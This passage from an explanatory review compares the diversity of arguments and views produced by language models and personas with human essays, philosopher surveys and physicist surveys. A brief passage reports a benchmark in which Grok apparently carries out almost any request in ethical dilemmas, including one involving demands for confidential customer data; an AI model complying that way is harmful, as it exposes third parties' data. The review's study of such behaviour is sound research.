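So models can write sets of essays that repeat themselves no more than people do, but the arguments in those sets are often different from the human ones. A model's set contained only about half of the distinct human main arguments, from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini. Gemini's very high unique rate barely helped it cover the human debate. Between 47.6% and 60.3% of the models' arguments in the *Times* debates matched something a human contributor wrote. For the *Boston Review* forums, the share was 27.6% with all the models pooled.

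Pooling the five models' sets raised coverage of human arguments to 73.9% in the *Times* debates and 63.1% in the forums. The pooled *Times* sets included 98.1% of the arguments that several people made, but only 67.8% of those that one person made. Coverage was also higher for two-sided questions (79.0%) than for open-ended ones (69.7%). Pooling helps because the models miss different arguments. On average, 2.45 of the five models produced a given human argument.

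The arguments that all five models missed tend to be narrow, but not all of them are eccentric. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, one of the four writers proposed raising entrance fees. No model did, although all five proposed reservations and restricted access, which none of the writers had defended. Two of the five writers on astrology attributed its appeal to the brain's tendency to look for patterns, and no model made that its main argument. In the Silicon Valley debate, the models' sets of arguments left out a human contributor's point that the technology industry's lack of diversity keeps it from seeing many citizens' needs. All five sets included the claim that the arrival of technology workers was a necessary corrective for failing public services, which no human contributor had made, so asking for different arguments had moved the models from one shared answer to another.

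The study has no second panel of people to show whether recovering half of the human arguments is a good result, but its figures allow a rough comparison. If 61.9% of human arguments had no match in their group, the other contributors to the debate matched only about 38% of them. A model that covers 50 to 55% of the distinct arguments is doing at least as well as the rest of the panel. An editor who looks for contrasting contributors will lower that 38%, so a fresh panel might do better. Still, recovering about half of the human arguments is weak evidence that a model's diverse set is narrower than a set of human essays of the same size. The evidence for narrowness is stronger in the question-only condition.

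### The reasons behind a shared argument

To study sub-arguments separately, Kim and colleagues chose 16 *Times* debates in which at least three people and all five question-only representatives had made the same main argument. They compared the sub-arguments, drawing equal numbers from each group. They applied both the usual rule for a match and a stricter one that counts only equivalent sub-arguments, not strongly overlapping ones.

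| Group | Unique sub-arguments, usual rule | Unique sub-arguments, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 41.0% | 94.9% |
| Question only, one essay per model | 9.1% | 60.6% |
| Diverse sets, one essay per model | 22.9% | 81.0% |
| Five models, same assigned writer | 6.8% | 56.4% |
| One model, different assigned writers | 18.4% | 72.7% |

The choice of rule changes the figures a great deal. The models' sub-arguments usually share a core idea but differ in the details, so most of them count as unique under the strict rule. The gap between people and question-only models hardly changes, though, at 32 percentage points under one rule and 34 under the other.

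The last row comes closest to measuring parallel instances of one model. Each essay came from a separate run in which the model imitated a different person. The rates ranged from 15.3% for GPT to 22.2% for MiniMax. Because the people in these 16 debates shared a main argument, the prompts for one debate differed mainly in biography and tone. Even when given different backgrounds, a model repeated reasons much more than the people it was imitating. The study doesn't give a comparable figure for repeated runs of one model without an assigned writer, so we can't tell whether the biographies added any variety beyond ordinary sampling.

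The biographies also didn't bring the models' reasons much closer to the human ones. Under the usual rule, the overlap between human and model sub-arguments was 43.8% in the question-only condition and 42.9% with assigned writers. Under the strict rule, it rose from 9.7% to 12.8%.

These 16 debates are not typical, since the researchers chose them for their agreement on a main argument. A looser test on 16 *Boston Review* forums used the largest group of like-minded people and the largest group of like-minded models in each forum, even if the two groups disagreed. In that test, 42.2% of the human sub-arguments and 16.3% of the models' were unique.

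A judge model compared human and machine sub-arguments with their sources hidden. The human ones stayed closer to particular cases and measures. One writer cited Hurricane Sandy as proof of inadequate flood protection, and another called for complex passwords and frequent software updates. On a similar subject, a model wrote that security failures impose costs on the public far beyond the company responsible. Models also used the phrase "research indicates" without naming any research. General reasons like these fit many essays, which may be why they recur.

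The same arguments can even appear on both sides of a question. In 26 two-sided debates, the researchers compared pairs of essays that took strong and opposite positions. Opposing model essays from the diverse sets shared 12.7% of their sub-arguments, compared with 6.5% for essays by people. In the doping debate, one model essay favored supervised legal doping because current testing already benefits rich athletes, who can afford drugs that escape detection. An opposing essay argued that legalization would benefit rich athletes, who can afford better drugs. A batch that splits evenly between yes and no may therefore contain fewer separate considerations than the split suggests.

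### Strength of stance and order of paragraphs

In the two-sided debates, essays that models wrote from the question alone supported the proposition somewhat more often than people's essays did (56.1% against 49.7%) and took a strong position on either side less often (63.4% against 76.1%). When the models were asked for a diverse set of essays, support fell to 49.6%, almost exactly the human figure, but strong positions rose only to 66.4%. A judge model assigned the labels, and one researcher who labeled 20 essays agreed with it on 14, which is a limited check on labels used to measure a 13-point gap in strong positions.

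The models' essays also followed a more regular plan. They tended to open with the thesis, give some support and finish with a proposal. In the *Times* debates, a supporting paragraph led straight to a proposal 29.4% of the time in question-only essays and 12.3% in human ones. People more often followed one supporting paragraph with another (50.5% against 36.0%). The longer *Boston Review* essays showed the same two differences. Consecutive rebuttal paragraphs, however, were more common among people in the *Times* and more common among models in *Boston Review*.

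The labels for a paragraph's role are also unreliable. The judge model matched the researchers' agreed labels only 51.3% of the time, and two researchers working separately agreed with each other 54.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% with a simpler set of labels for whether a paragraph argues, explains, narrates or describes. By those labels, 71.5% of human paragraphs in the *Times* debates were argument, compared with 89.7% in the diverse sets and 89.1% with assigned writers. The models were told to ground their essays in evidence and reasoning, which could account for part of that difference.

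### Whether distinct arguments are better

A unique rate counts distinct arguments regardless of their quality or relevance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't claim that the human essays are more accurate or more persuasive.

The study has some evidence on the essays' quality, from six automatic evaluators rather than human readers. Two were reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers and which developers use in post-training. Two were procedures in which a language model picks the better of two answers. The other two were a language model that rated 15 aspects of argument quality and a reward model for creative writing. In 102 debates, the researchers compared essays whose main argument someone else in the same group had also made with essays whose main argument was unique. Under every evaluator, the essays with shared arguments won in most debates,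 whether people or models had written them. They won in 59.3% to 74.7% of debates, depending on the comparison, and only the 59.3% result was not statistically significant.

One could take this as a sign that common arguments really are better. The rating of argument quality supports that reading a little, since it favored common arguments in 62.0% of debates for human essays and 63.7% for the models'. But the evaluators also have tastes that don't depend on the argument. In 550 pairs of essays in which a person and a model made equivalent main arguments, both general reward models favored the model's essay in every debate with a clear result. The argument-quality rating did so in 96.2% of debates, while the creative-writing evaluator was evenly split. Evaluators with such a strong preference for the way models write may also favor human essays that happen to resemble that writing. (What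 this preference could do to a model in training belongs with the explanations of convergence.)

### Invited writers, judge models and memory

Editors who want a lively debate probably raise the human unique rate by their choice of contributors. *Dear NYT, Better Teachers?*, a post critical of Room for Debate on the blog The Becoming Radical, described the series as designed to offer differing perspectives.

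The selection of contributors didn't always produce variety. GOOD's *The New York Times' White People Problem* criticized a debate about wealth inequality for having nine financial experts, none of them a person of color. Thorne's *Academic Questions Authors in New York Times Peer Review Debate* reports that three contributors to one debate had recently co-written an article about academic publishing. So the panels were sometimes narrower than the public, or even than the relevant experts. These two cases don't show how editors usually chose.

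The objection affects only the human figure. Even if the editors' choices had doubled the human unique rate, unselected writers would have scored about 33%, still far above the models' 3.4%. Reducing each model to one representative is a more serious problem because it lowers the 3.4% itself. Both problems affect the sub-argument results less, because those results compare people who had reached the same main argument, and the assigned-writer condition gives each model the backgrounds of the people the editors chose. Even with those backgrounds, a single model gave unique reasons at less than half the human rate.

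Could errors by the judge model have produced the gap? For the main arguments they would have to be enormous and one-sided. Suppose the five representatives were really as varied as human arguments, with 65.3% unique. Each has four chances of a false match, so a false-match rate of *f* would reduce the measured rate to

0.653 × (1 − *f*)⁴

At 7%, the judge's overall rate of disagreement with each researcher, this comes to about 49%. To reach 3.4%, the judge would have to wrongly match about 52% of the pairs of model arguments that differ, while making almost no such errors with human arguments. Smaller biases are still possible, because the researchers checked the extraction of main arguments only on human essays and don't report the judge's accuracy separately for human and model pairs. If the judge tends to summarize smooth, general essays in stock sentences, the models' arguments will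 look somewhat more alike than they are.

The five models may also have seen the older debates in training, and might all be repeating the same well-known essay. To check, Kim and colleagues looked separately at the six newest *Boston Review* forums, published from May 2025 to February 2026. In these, 84.0% of human main arguments and 35.6% of the models' were unique, and the diverse sets recovered 53.8% of the human arguments. The gap is still wide, but the test is limited. Only Gemini's training data predates all six forums. Just one forum clearly postdates GPT's training data, and one Claude's, while the developers of DeepSeek and MiniMax haven't disclosed their cutoff dates. The models' share of unique arguments was also nearly double the 18.4% for the full set of forums, which may be chance in so small a group.

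### Factual claims and the comparison with web search

Essays contain factual claims as well as arguments, and the claims can vary even when the argument stays the same. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of such claims in answers from 27 models that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba released between late 2022 and August 2025. The 155 topics included nuclear weapons, universal basic income and the Falklands War. On every topic, each model received 200 differently worded requests, such as a request for an essay. It answered each one twice, once from memory and once with passages from web pages added to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation), for a total of 1.7 million answers across all models.

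A language model broke the answers into about 70 million claims. A second program put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. This is stricter than embedding similarity, which gives "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its denial a score of 0.94. The researchers then computed the effective number of claims for each topic.

A source with many rare claims takes longer to reveal its variety than a repetitive one, so samples of equal size would flatter the repetitive source. Wright and colleagues therefore compared samples of equal coverage, meaning the share of everything a source would say that consists of claims already in the sample. They estimated it from the rarest groups:

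coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × [(n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

Here n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of groups with exactly one claim, and f₂ is the number with exactly two. If a sample of 100 claims has 20 groups of one and 10 groups of two, its coverage is about 0.80, so roughly one in five new claims would belong to a group not yet seen. For each topic, the researchers randomly discarded claims from each model's sample until its coverage matched that of the sample with the lowest coverage.

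The baseline was up to 40 pages from a Google search for the topic's name. Its effective number of claims averaged 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, and GPT-5 about 16% less varied than search. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, mistakenly gives the second figure as 18.7%. The true gap is probably larger, because the search pages often had lower coverage than the models and the researchers couldn't correct for that.

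Variety nevertheless increased over time in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, and GPT-5's effective number was more than five times that of GPT-4o, released a year earlier. Retrieval also increased variety, adding about 657 to the average effective number of 940 for answers from memory. Larger models, though, were less varied than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that large models memorize more and so repeat the same material more reliably. Another possibility is that small models make more mistakes, which would raise their effective number because the measure counts a false claim as another distinct claim.

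The claims that models repeated most often were broad and familiar. For topics tied to particular countries, the models' claims from memory matched the English Wikipedia more than the local-language one in five of the eight countries tested, and the local version did not match significantly better in any of them. All the prompts were in English, which partly explains the closer match to the English Wikipedia.

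One model can show both a growing variety of facts and a convergence of main arguments. A hundred essays in favor of universal basic income might cite several hundred different findings, from pilot schemes to poverty statistics, and still defend it for the same reason. Some of the variety also came from the 200 wordings of the requests rather than from repeated sampling. Like the multilingual comparison with human answers, the search baseline compares one model with many people, since the 40 web pages have many authors. On these topics, the search gave more varied information than the models did, at least up to GPT-5, the newest model in the study and now more than a year old.

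## Philosophy and philosophy of science as test cases

Editors chose the contributors to the newspaper and magazine debates, so those essays can't show how the people who study a question divide over it. A large survey of professional philosophers does show this for philosophy, but it covers their positions and not their arguments. Comparing a batch of instances with the survey can reveal that the batch leaves out a view that a fifth of philosophers hold, but not whether instances with the same view would defend it in the same way.

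### How philosophers divide

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the 2020 PhilPapers Survey online in October and November of that year. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them faculty members in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone received 40 main questions and ten chosen at random from another 60, and could choose to answer the rest. Respondents could accept a position, lean toward it, lean against it or reject it, and could also write in an alternative. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned toward each position on five questions.

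| Question | Positions |
|---|---|
| Free will | Compatible with determinism 59.2%, real but incompatible with it 18.8%, nonexistent 11.2%, other 11.4% |
| Mind | Physical 51.9%, not physical 32.1%, other 15.9% |
| God | Atheism 66.9%, theism 18.9%, other 14.0% |
| Eating animals | Meat is permissible 48.0%, only other animal products are 26.5%, neither is 18.4%, other 9.9% |
| Science | Realism 72.4%, anti-realism 15.0%, other 12.8% |

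The answers on free will vary a lot for a question with a clear majority view. Their effective number is about three, counting "other" as a position, which means they are about as diverse as answers split evenly among three positions.

The survey is an imperfect baseline. Three-quarters of the invited philosophers didn't complete it, and nearly all the questions come from the English-language analytic tradition. Its percentages matter to someone who runs a hundred instances to learn how philosophers divide, but a model doesn't otherwise need to match them, since the majority view of free will, for example, may be correct.

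### Models answering for themselves

The simplest comparison gives models the survey without assigning them a persona. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how David Freeborn, a professor at the university's London campus, did this with a variety of models. He found that the models "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree". He was surprised to see this in models that their developers market as ideologically different, such as Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok.

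On eating animals, the models favored vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. Philosophers are almost evenly split, with 48.0% on one side and 44.9% on the other, so the models agreed on an answer that about half of philosophers reject. Freeborn suggests training data and system prompts (standing instructions that a developer adds to a conversation) as possible causes. Freeborn hesitates to call the answers beliefs, because models often play a role that the prompt suggests and may change their answers under pressure. The university's article doesn't give the number of runs or the wording of the prompts, so its finding is about agreement between models and provides little evidence about repeated runs of one model.

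Users of LessWrong, an online forum, have made similar comparisons informally. Satron's *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 the same prompt: "How would you answer these philosophical questions if you had opinions on them?" This wording lets a model take a side without claiming to have opinions, which may bring out positions that a more direct question would not.

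The answers also included brief reasons. DeepSeek-R1's answer was Platonism, the view that numbers and other abstract objects exist. The reason given was that mathematical entities seem to exist abstractly, although the opposing view offers pragmatic alternatives. A reason this short is closer to an explanation of the position than to an argument for it.

In early 2026, another LessWrong user gave each model the survey five times at its default temperature, a small test of whether a model repeats its answers. The answers were very uniform on several questions that divide philosophers.

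| Question | Philosophers | Models, five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Is some knowledge independent of experience? | 72.8% yes | 100% yes |
| Would you push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five people? | 22.0% yes | 0% yes |
| Would you leave the trolley on course for five people when you could divert it toward one? | 13.3% yes | 0% yes |
| Does consciousness pose a "hard problem"? | 62% yes | 90% yes |
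| Should we revise our racial categories? | 32% yes | 83% yes |

The two strongest models in the test, Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, also gave the same answer to Newcomb's problem every time. In this puzzle, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. Both models took only the closed box. Among philosophers, 31.2% would do so, 39.0% would take both boxes, and the rest gave some other answer.

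Five runs are too few to establish that a model never gives an answer. A model that pushed the man 22% of the time, as philosophers do, would still have about a 29% chance of not pushing in any of its five runs. But the test included at least four models, and at that rate the chance of no push in twenty runs is 0.7%. So the models as a group almost certainly choose this answer less often than philosophers do. The same model sometimes answered other questions differently across runs. GPT-4o, for instance, rejected immortality in four of its five runs.

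Models that agree about positions can still behave differently. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, in which Benedict Brady tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 100 everyday ethical dilemmas. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok carried out almost any request.

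Both results can hold because choosing the correct theory in a survey is a different task from responding to a request in a dilemma. Developers train their models to different standards for refusal, which could make models behave very differently even when their stated ethics are the same. Pooling models from several developers may therefore add more variety on practical dilemmas than on theoretical questions. The scoring warrants some caution because three models decided by majority vote whether each response leaned toward duty or toward outcomes, and all three came from companies whose models were being tested.

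### A profession of simulated philosophers

A model answering for itself could give uniform answers because it has a settled view. A harder test is whether it can reproduce disagreement when prompted to answer as particular people. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, collected the public profiles of 277 real philosophers and their 5,281 answers to the survey's 100 questions. They then had seven models answer as each philosopher: GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 4B), and a version of Llama that they had trained further on philosophers' answers.

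Each persona prompt gave the philosopher's university, the place and year of their doctorate, up to five areas of specialization and up to eight areas of interest. The prompt then posed one survey question and listed the possible answers. The model had to reply with only its chosen options, so the experiment contains no arguments.

Shi and Haupt converted the answers to a scale from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept" and computed each question's variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance averaged 0.062 for the philosophers, 0.043 for Claude, 0.042 for the original Llama, and between 0.026 and 0.029 for the other models, so the philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times the models'. Squaring the distances exaggerates these gaps. The philosophers' answers were typically about 0.25 from the mean, and those of GPT-5.1, the least varied model, were about 0.16 from it.

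Claude gave the same answer for every persona on ten of the 100 questions, and the original Llama did so on seven. The philosophers agreed most on whether other minds exist, with a variance of 0.002, and least on arguments for the existence of God, with a variance of 0.17.

Part of the models' uniformity comes from the temperature, which Shi and Haupt set to zero to remove the effect of random sampling. Suppose a model gives every persona the survey's probabilities on free will, with 59% for the majority view and the rest divided among the alternatives. At a temperature of 1, the distribution of its 277 answers would closely match the profession's. At zero, all 277 personas would give the majority view, leaving no variance. The experiment thus measures how much the persona changes the model's most likely answer, and it may understate the variety users would see in ordinary use. Shi and Haupt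 list the effect of temperature as a question for later work.

Sampling at a higher temperature would bring back variety on single questions, but not necessarily the correlations between answers to different questions. For example, physicalists about the mind tend to be atheists, with a correlation of about 0.52 in the human data. Each prompt contained only one question, so the prompt about God didn't include the persona's answer about the mind. The two answers could be related only through the persona's profile, and extra randomness in each would weaken that relation.

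Another problem is that 81% of the possible human answers are missing. Philosophers skipped many questions, so an average question had only about 53 answers. Shi and Haupt assume that philosophers skipped questions because they hadn't thought much about them, not because of the positions they held. Even if so, those philosophers might have given more neutral answers if pressed, which would have lowered the human variance. The models had to answer for those philosophers too, although between 30% and 64% of the models' answers were also missing. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that each philosopher answered. The missing answers could plausibly explain much of the gap with Claude, but they would need to have a stronger effect to explain why the human variance is 2.4 times that of GPT-5.1.

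### Specialists who think what their titles suggest

The remaining differences among the personas often did not match those among the philosophers surveyed. Shi and Haupt checked about 9,000 possible links between a philosopher's background and their positions. The strongest was in GPT-5.1, where specializing in the philosophy of biology correlated at 0.93 with the biological view of personal identity, which holds that a person is a living organism and survives as long as the organism does. Among the survey's 1,785 respondents, the strongest link was 0.29, between specializing in metaphysics and a strong form of realism about what exists.

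The contrast between 0.93 and 0.29 somewhat overstates the difference. The largest of thousands of correlations will usually be higher in a small sample with a lot of missing data, because chance has more influence there. The largest correlation in the sample of 277 philosophers was 0.57, which is the fairer comparison with the model's 0.93.

The specialism and the view have little in common apart from the word "biology", and the full survey shows no significant link between them. In four of the models, however, the biological view was on average 43 percentage points more common among specialists than among other personas. Similarly, GPT-5.1 and Claude strongly associated specialists in logic with logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic. The models seem to have matched words in the profile to words in the answers.

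In other cases the models exaggerated a real tendency. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 points more likely than their colleagues to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reasoning. In the models, the gap averaged 69 points. The sample of 277 gives a gap of 1.9 points, but it contains fewer than five of these specialists, so the full survey is more reliable.

Shi and Haupt offer theism as an example of a link the models got right. In the survey, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, compared with 17.0% of other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 produced a correlation of 0.88 between the specialism and theism. The direction is correct, but the size can't be, because no correlation between a specialism and a belief exceeds 0.29 in the full survey. The 61-point gap is compatible with a modest correlation when specialists are few, because most theists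 in the profession then work on something else. A correlation of 0.88 would require nearly all theists to be specialists in the philosophy of religion and nearly all those specialists to be theists.

This matters to anyone who assigns specialisms to parallel instances in the hope of getting different views. A batch with one persona from each field may look varied, but twenty philosophers of religion would probably all be theists, and the theist who works on metaphysics or ethics would rarely appear. (Whether personas of ordinary citizens suffer from the same stereotyping belongs with the effects of persona prompts in general.)

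### Fewer dimensions of disagreement

Philosophers' views are also related to one another in more complicated ways than the models' answers. Shi and Haupt measured this with principal component analysis, which looks for groups of questions, called components, whose answers vary together. The more variance a few components explain, the better a few of a person's views predict the rest. The six largest components explained 22.4% of the variance in the philosophers' answers and 28.0% to 33.5% in the models'.

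The largest human component combined questions from logic, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind. Questions about consciousness and the mind dominated the largest components in GPT-4o and Claude. Shi and Haupt conclude that models group questions by surface topic, which seems too harsh in Claude's case. Claude's largest component sets functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, against dualism and two arguments for the existence of God. This resembles the familiar division between naturalists and their opponents. The human data show a similar division, with physicalism correlated with atheism.

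A more direct test compares the correlation between each pair of questions in the human data with the correlation between the same pair in a model's answers. Claude matched the human data best of the seven models, but it scored only 0.156, where 1 is a perfect match. Even a perfect simulation would have scored below 1, because philosophers skipped questions. If they had skipped at random, only about ten of the 277 would have answered both questions in a given pair, and a correlation among ten people is mostly noise. The real overlap was probably larger, because some people answer nearly everything, but the low score still reflects gaps in the human data as well as the models' faults.

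Shi and Haupt also tried to improve Llama with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer in a pair over the other. They used 3,434 pairs from 226 philosophers who took an earlier version of the survey in 2009. In each pair, the preferred answer was the philosopher's own and the other was its reverse, such as "reject" in place of "accept".

After this training, the overall pattern of correlations between questions was closer to the human one, with the measured discrepancy down by 60%. The answers also became less varied, as the variance dropped from 0.042 to 0.028 and the number of questions on which every persona gave the same answer rose from seven to fifteen. The model became more accurate on some divisive subjects. For example, its typical error on the philosophy of religion fell from 0.69 to 0.32.

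One reason accuracy and variety can move in opposite directions is that the trained model gave more agnostic answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a neutral answer is never wrong by more than 0.5, whereas a firm answer can be wrong by 1. A model that learns to avoid large errors may therefore learn to give answers near 0.5. Shi and Haupt mention overfitting and the small amount of training data as other possible causes, and their experiment can't separate the causes.

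### Physicists and philosophers on scientific realism

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) reached a much more favorable verdict on simulated experts in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, a study of the debate over scientific realism. Scientific realism is the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can see, such as electrons. Its main rival, instrumentalism, is the view that theories are tools for prediction. The study started from an existing survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements from 0 ("completely wrong") to 100 ("exactly right"). The statements ranged from "Electrons exist" to the claim that general relativity is a tool for making predictions and not the discovery of an underlying order.

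They then prompted GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to answer as each of the 535 people. They chose this model because it predates the survey's publication and so couldn't have memorized the results. The prompt for a physicist stated the person's field, their years of research, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental and basic or applied. The prompt for a philosopher stated the person's own position in the debate, such as structural realism, which made the task considerably easier.

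On average across the 30 statements, the mean ratings of people and personas differed by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. For physicists, the difference ranged from 0.3 points on the existence of electrons to 24.6 on the statement about general relativity. Physicists were more realist than philosophers among both people and personas, but the gap was 4.3 points for people and 2.3 for personas.

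Pizzochero and Dellaferrera describe the two populations as very similar, but whether 8 points is a small difference depends on how much two groups of people would differ. If physicists' ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the averages of two random groups of 384 would typically be less than 2 points apart. By that standard, the personas are recognizably a different population, though their ratings follow the same broad pattern. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also point out that the spreads of human and machine ratings overlap for every statement, but this is a weak test because two groups can overlap a great deal and still have clearly different averages.

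Individual ratings differed more. People's ratings were more spread out than the personas', with standard deviations higher by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. The personas' ratings formed a bell curve, while people's were either spread over the whole scale or, about twice as often, bunched near one end. The personas therefore included neither the committed realists nor the committed skeptics who appeared in the survey.

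The personas were also more coherent, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers on a scale from 0 to 50. This sounds like an advantage, but it depends on how the score works. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera took the 22 statements that clearly favor one side and, in effect, reversed the ratings of the instrumentalist ones, so that a high number always meant realism. For each person they computed the standard deviation σ of these numbers, and the group's score was

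coherence = 50 − average σ

A realist who gives 100 to every realist statement and 0 to every instrumentalist one has a σ of zero and gets the full 50, as does someone who answers 50 to everything. A realist who gives half the statements a converted rating of 100 and the other half 60 has a σ of 20 and gets only 30, despite never taking the other side. Moderate ratings may therefore partly explain both the personas' higher coherence and their narrower spread.

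The format could have contributed too. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote all 30 ratings in one reply, so its earlier ratings were part of the input for each new one. In Shi and Haupt's design, by contrast, a persona had no record of its earlier answers. A batch of instances that each answer a whole questionnaire may therefore appear more consistent than a batch that answers one question per run, even with the same model and personas.

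### How averages match while individuals converge

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a group's average and its variety are separate quantities. Suppose five physicists and the personas based on them rate a statement as follows:

| Physicist | Person's rating | Persona's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45 |
| 2 | 25 | 48 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 75 | 52 |
| 5 | 100 | 55 |
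| Average | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 35.4 | 3.4 |

The averages are identical and the personas are in the right order, but the typical persona is 27 points away from the person it represents. A researcher who wanted only the average would see no problem, but no persona expresses the view of the physicist who thinks the statement is completely wrong.

This kind of shrinkage can occur without any bias in the model. We can infer little about a person's views from a profile, so the best guess is close to the average for everyone. If a profile accounts for 10% of the variance in people's views, the guesses that minimize squared error have only 10% of the human variance. To recover the full range, the model has to draw an answer at random from the range of views such a person might hold, rather than choose the most likely one.

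By this reasoning, the answers from the models in Shi and Haupt's study should arguably have been even more uniform. The strongest real correlation between a single background trait and a view is 0.29, which accounts for only about 8% of the variance in that view. A whole profile will account for more, but the models' answers had 42% to 69% of the human variance at a temperature of zero, where there is no random sampling. Much of that variance must have come from treating the profiles as more informative than they were, as with the philosophers of biology.

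The errors for individual philosophers support this. Across the 100 questions, the typical distance between a persona's answer and the real philosopher's was about 0.24. Ignoring the profiles and giving every philosopher the average human answer to each question would have produced an error of about 0.25 or slightly less. The personas differed from one another, but on the whole these differences did little to make them resemble the real philosophers.

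### Disputes within science

Scientists as well as philosophers debate some of the survey's questions, including which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, questions about theories of consciousness, and whether natural selection acts on genes or on larger units. The models' errors were smallest in the philosophy of science, at 0.193, and were also below the overall average in the philosophy of mind, at 0.219. They were largest in religion, at 0.368. Shi and Haupt suggest that models do better where the profession has an established consensus and worse where personal conviction matters. However, a small error is easy to achieve on a question where people disagree little, and it doesn't show that a model can represent the disagreement that exists.

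The answers on quantum mechanics show stereotyping again. Hidden-variable theories hold that particles have definite properties that standard quantum theory leaves out. In GPT-5.1's answers, support for these theories correlated most strongly with a specialization in 17th- and 18th-century philosophy (0.70). No link between specialization and position in the full survey is half as strong. Perhaps the model associated those centuries with a clockwork picture of nature.

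How much the answers about consciousness converged depended on the theory in question. Before Llama's extra training, its personas were nearly unanimous about functionalism, with an entropy of 0.21 bits, where 0 means that all the answers are the same. They were much more divided about panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of all matter, at 0.99 bits. Training reversed this pattern, raising the entropy for functionalism to 1.03 bits and lowering it for panpsychism to 0.38. For the theory that mental states are identical with brain states, entropy fell from 0.69 bits to zero. A single figure for variety on consciousness would have hidden these changes.

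When a scientific question is controversial only among the public, however, models can agree because they are accurate. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding* describes a test in which Rayner gave Grok-4 and four other leading models ten statements that polarize Americans. Two of the statements were that the Earth is 6,000 years old and that it is about 4.5 billion years old. Geologists agree on the second, so a model that chooses it every time is accurate.

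Experts disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, and a survey of their positions can hide differences in their arguments. Two physicists may both accept the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. One may accept it because it needs no special rule for what happens during a measurement, and the other because it avoids influences that travel faster than light.

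## What a persona prompt changes

Persona prompts vary greatly in length. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) used prompts as short as "You are an elementary school teacher." *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues) used profiles of 26 attributes, including religion, income, hobbies and criminal record. Either kind of prompt could change an answer's voice, conclusion or reasons. The two physicists who accept the many-worlds interpretation differ only in their reasons.

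### What the added text does inside the model

A persona prompt changes the probabilities of a model's outputs without changing its weights. Describing a cardiologist makes the language and concerns of cardiologists more probable, to the extent that the model learned them in training. The prompt adds no information beyond any facts in the description.

Such a shift can still make a large difference. An argument that appears once in 10,000 runs will almost certainly be missing from a batch of 100, but if a persona raised its frequency to once in 20 runs (an invented figure), the batch would have a 99% chance of containing it. Changing the persona won't help with an argument that the model wouldn't produce under any description.

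In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain traced where in a model the persona description takes effect. They had models answer multiple-choice questions as, for example, a "good student" or a "bad student". Each layer of these models has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The researchers picked questions that a model got right with one persona and wrong with another. They reran the wrong case with one component's internal values copied from the right case, and measured how far the correct answer's score recovered.

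In Poonia and Jain's main model, a Llama with one billion parameters, the largest effects came from MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. Copying the first MLP layer's values at the persona word alone worked nearly as well as copying them at every position. They conclude that the early layers build a richer representation of the persona word, which the middle attention layers then use to choose an answer. This helps explain how one word can influence an answer much later in the text. But the models were tiny by current standards and answered with single letters, so the experiment can't show whether a persona changes an argument.

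A larger model can keep some of its default identity under a persona prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to its usual role as an assistant. When Llama 3.3 70B was prompted to play an engineer and asked whether it was a language model, it answered that it was, but that it was also an engineer. When researchers pushed its internal activity away from the assistant direction, it answered that it was not a language model. The prompt alone seems to have added the engineer role without replacing the assistant.

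### Telling a new voice from a new argument

A change of voice is the easiest to detect. If vocabulary and sentence length differ between personas but a judge extracts the same arguments from their essays, only the voice has changed. A change of conclusion shows up as a different split between positions, such as when one persona defends free will in 80% of runs and another in 30%. To detect a change of reasons, researchers need to compare essays that reach the same conclusion, because essays on opposite sides usually give different reasons anyway.

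Each of these effects also has to exceed the ordinary variation between runs of one persona. A suitable experiment would rerun one persona on one model, then change only the persona, and then change only the model. The figures in this table are invented and give the share of answer pairs that differ in each respect.

| Pairs compared (invented figures) | Different style | Different conclusion | Different reasons for the same conclusion |
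|---|---|---|---|
| Same persona, same model | 10% | 20% | 40% |
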